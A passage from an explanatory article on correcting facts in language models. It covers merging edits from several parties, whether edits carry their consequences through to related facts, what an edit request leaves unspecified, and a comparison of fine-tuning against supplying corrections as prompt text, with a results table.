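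Exact merging still doesn't determine who is right. The theorem holds however the edits are distributed, but it guarantees only the result a central editor would have produced. If one party changes an answer to 1897 and another changes it to 1903, a central editor using this formula blends the two, and so does an exact merge. Sugawara and Okada leave conflicting edits to future work. A provider would have to settle the conflict before the parties compute their edits, which is awkward in a system designed so that the server never sees what they asked for.

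### Whether the consequences follow

Changing the bridge's opening date should also change the model's answers about its age and perhaps its heritage listing. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits for testing such knock-on effects. According to Hase and colleagues, this and similar work showed that edited models often hold inconsistent beliefs.

To get a precise standard for what an edited model should believe, Hase and colleagues generated an artificial set of sentences about people and things from Wikidata, with known dependencies between facts, such as the effect of a person's education on their likely occupation. They trained a small language model of 83 million parameters on these sentences and fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same data. Then they gave both the same corrections. One correction changed a woman's place of education, which should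 have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

The language model learned the edited facts perfectly, but when an edit should have changed a related answer, it gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It didn't even reliably accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it. The edits left facts about other people almost unchanged. The model was tiny and never properly learned the meaning of "and" or "not", and the researchers say a larger one might do better.

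The provider can avoid relying on such inferences by working out the consequences itself and editing each one. A merging operator helps because it produces a single outcome that includes the bridge's date, span and listing. But these extra edits concern the same bridge, so they bring back the problem of shared keys. No one can list every consequence in advance, either. For example, a correction that makes the bridge six years older may also make it the oldest in the county.

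### What a bare edit request leaves out

Hase and colleagues argue that these failures are partly a problem of definition, because researchers often haven't said what an edited model should believe. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or something else. A correction saying only that the bridge isn't listed is similarly ambiguous, since it fits three outcomes equally well. The merging theory at least makes the choice explicit by measuring distances, whereas with an editor the choice is a side effect of changing the model's numbers.

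They also point out that developers want a model to accept any edit they make, however much it contradicts what the model learned before, while a model that talks to the public should doubt some of what it hears. Tests of model editing usually don't specify which behaviour is correct. In their own test, they give each correction a stated weight. The Bayesian reasoner treats it as, for example, 1,000 new observations, or as just enough evidence to raise the new answer's probability to 95%. A provider could set this weight based on the evidence it has for the correction. In the editing formula, by contrast, five agreeing claims without evidence have more influence than one archival record.

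Editing the weights so that the model reports a dispute would be harder still. A model can express 80% confidence in 1897 by giving that answer a probability of 80%, or by writing that it is 80% sure. Hase and colleagues note that editing one of these needn't change the other, and that researchers don't know which better reflects what a given model has learned. An edit could split the probability between two dates and still leave the model stating whichever date it produces as if it were certain.

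Finally, nearly all the tests measure how well an editor can replace a true answer with a false one. This is convenient because the researchers know the model's original answer. But in earlier work, inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so editors may succeed less often on correction requests than the rates above suggest.

### Corrections the model reads

A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model the corrected facts as text. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 1,500 problems that require several steps of reasoning. The researchers identified the necessary facts each model didn't know, then supplied them in the prompt, in an external store or by fine-tuning. They used ordinary fine-tuning, not the formula above.

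On 500 questions based on Wikidata, a model passed only if its answer was right and its reasoning agreed with every necessary fact.

| Passed | Qwen-3 1.7B | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.2 11B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 5% | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Trained on the missing facts | 5% | 10% | 13% | not tested |
| Missing facts in the prompt | 84% | 78% | 13% | 71% |
| Missing facts for all 500 questions in the prompt | 22% | 52% | 14% | 71% |
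| The same facts in a searchable store | 9% | 25% | 11% | not tested |

Fine-tuning barely helped, while adding text to the prompt greatly helped three of the four models. The exception, Llama, shows that a model can fail to use the right fact even when it is in the prompt. Irrelevant corrections hurt the smaller Qwen model most and GPT-4.1-mini not at all. All four models are well behind the best ones now available, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

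The last row matters most for a large provider, which can't put every correction it has accepted into each prompt. The system in that row splits a question into parts and looks up a fact for each. It did worse than the Qwen models did when given the whole list.

The benefits were also much smaller in programming, where the missing facts were about how to use software libraries. The reasoning model o4-mini took account of every necessary fact in 77% of the tasks, but it both did this and produced a working program in only 41%. Feng and colleagues found that one early error often caused errors in later steps. Supplying a fact, through the weights or as text, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will work out its consequences correctly.

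But text has an advantage in carrying out a collective decision that these scores don't measure. Entries with different dates stay separate, so a program can find the conflict before the model answers. It can also check the date, span and listing against the listing rule, and show an auditor which request led to which entry. An edit to the weights merges all of this into one matrix. If the archive later proves that the bridge opened in 1903, the provider can replace a line in the store. With edited weights, it would have to make another edit, then test with many different wordings whether the model still answers 1897.
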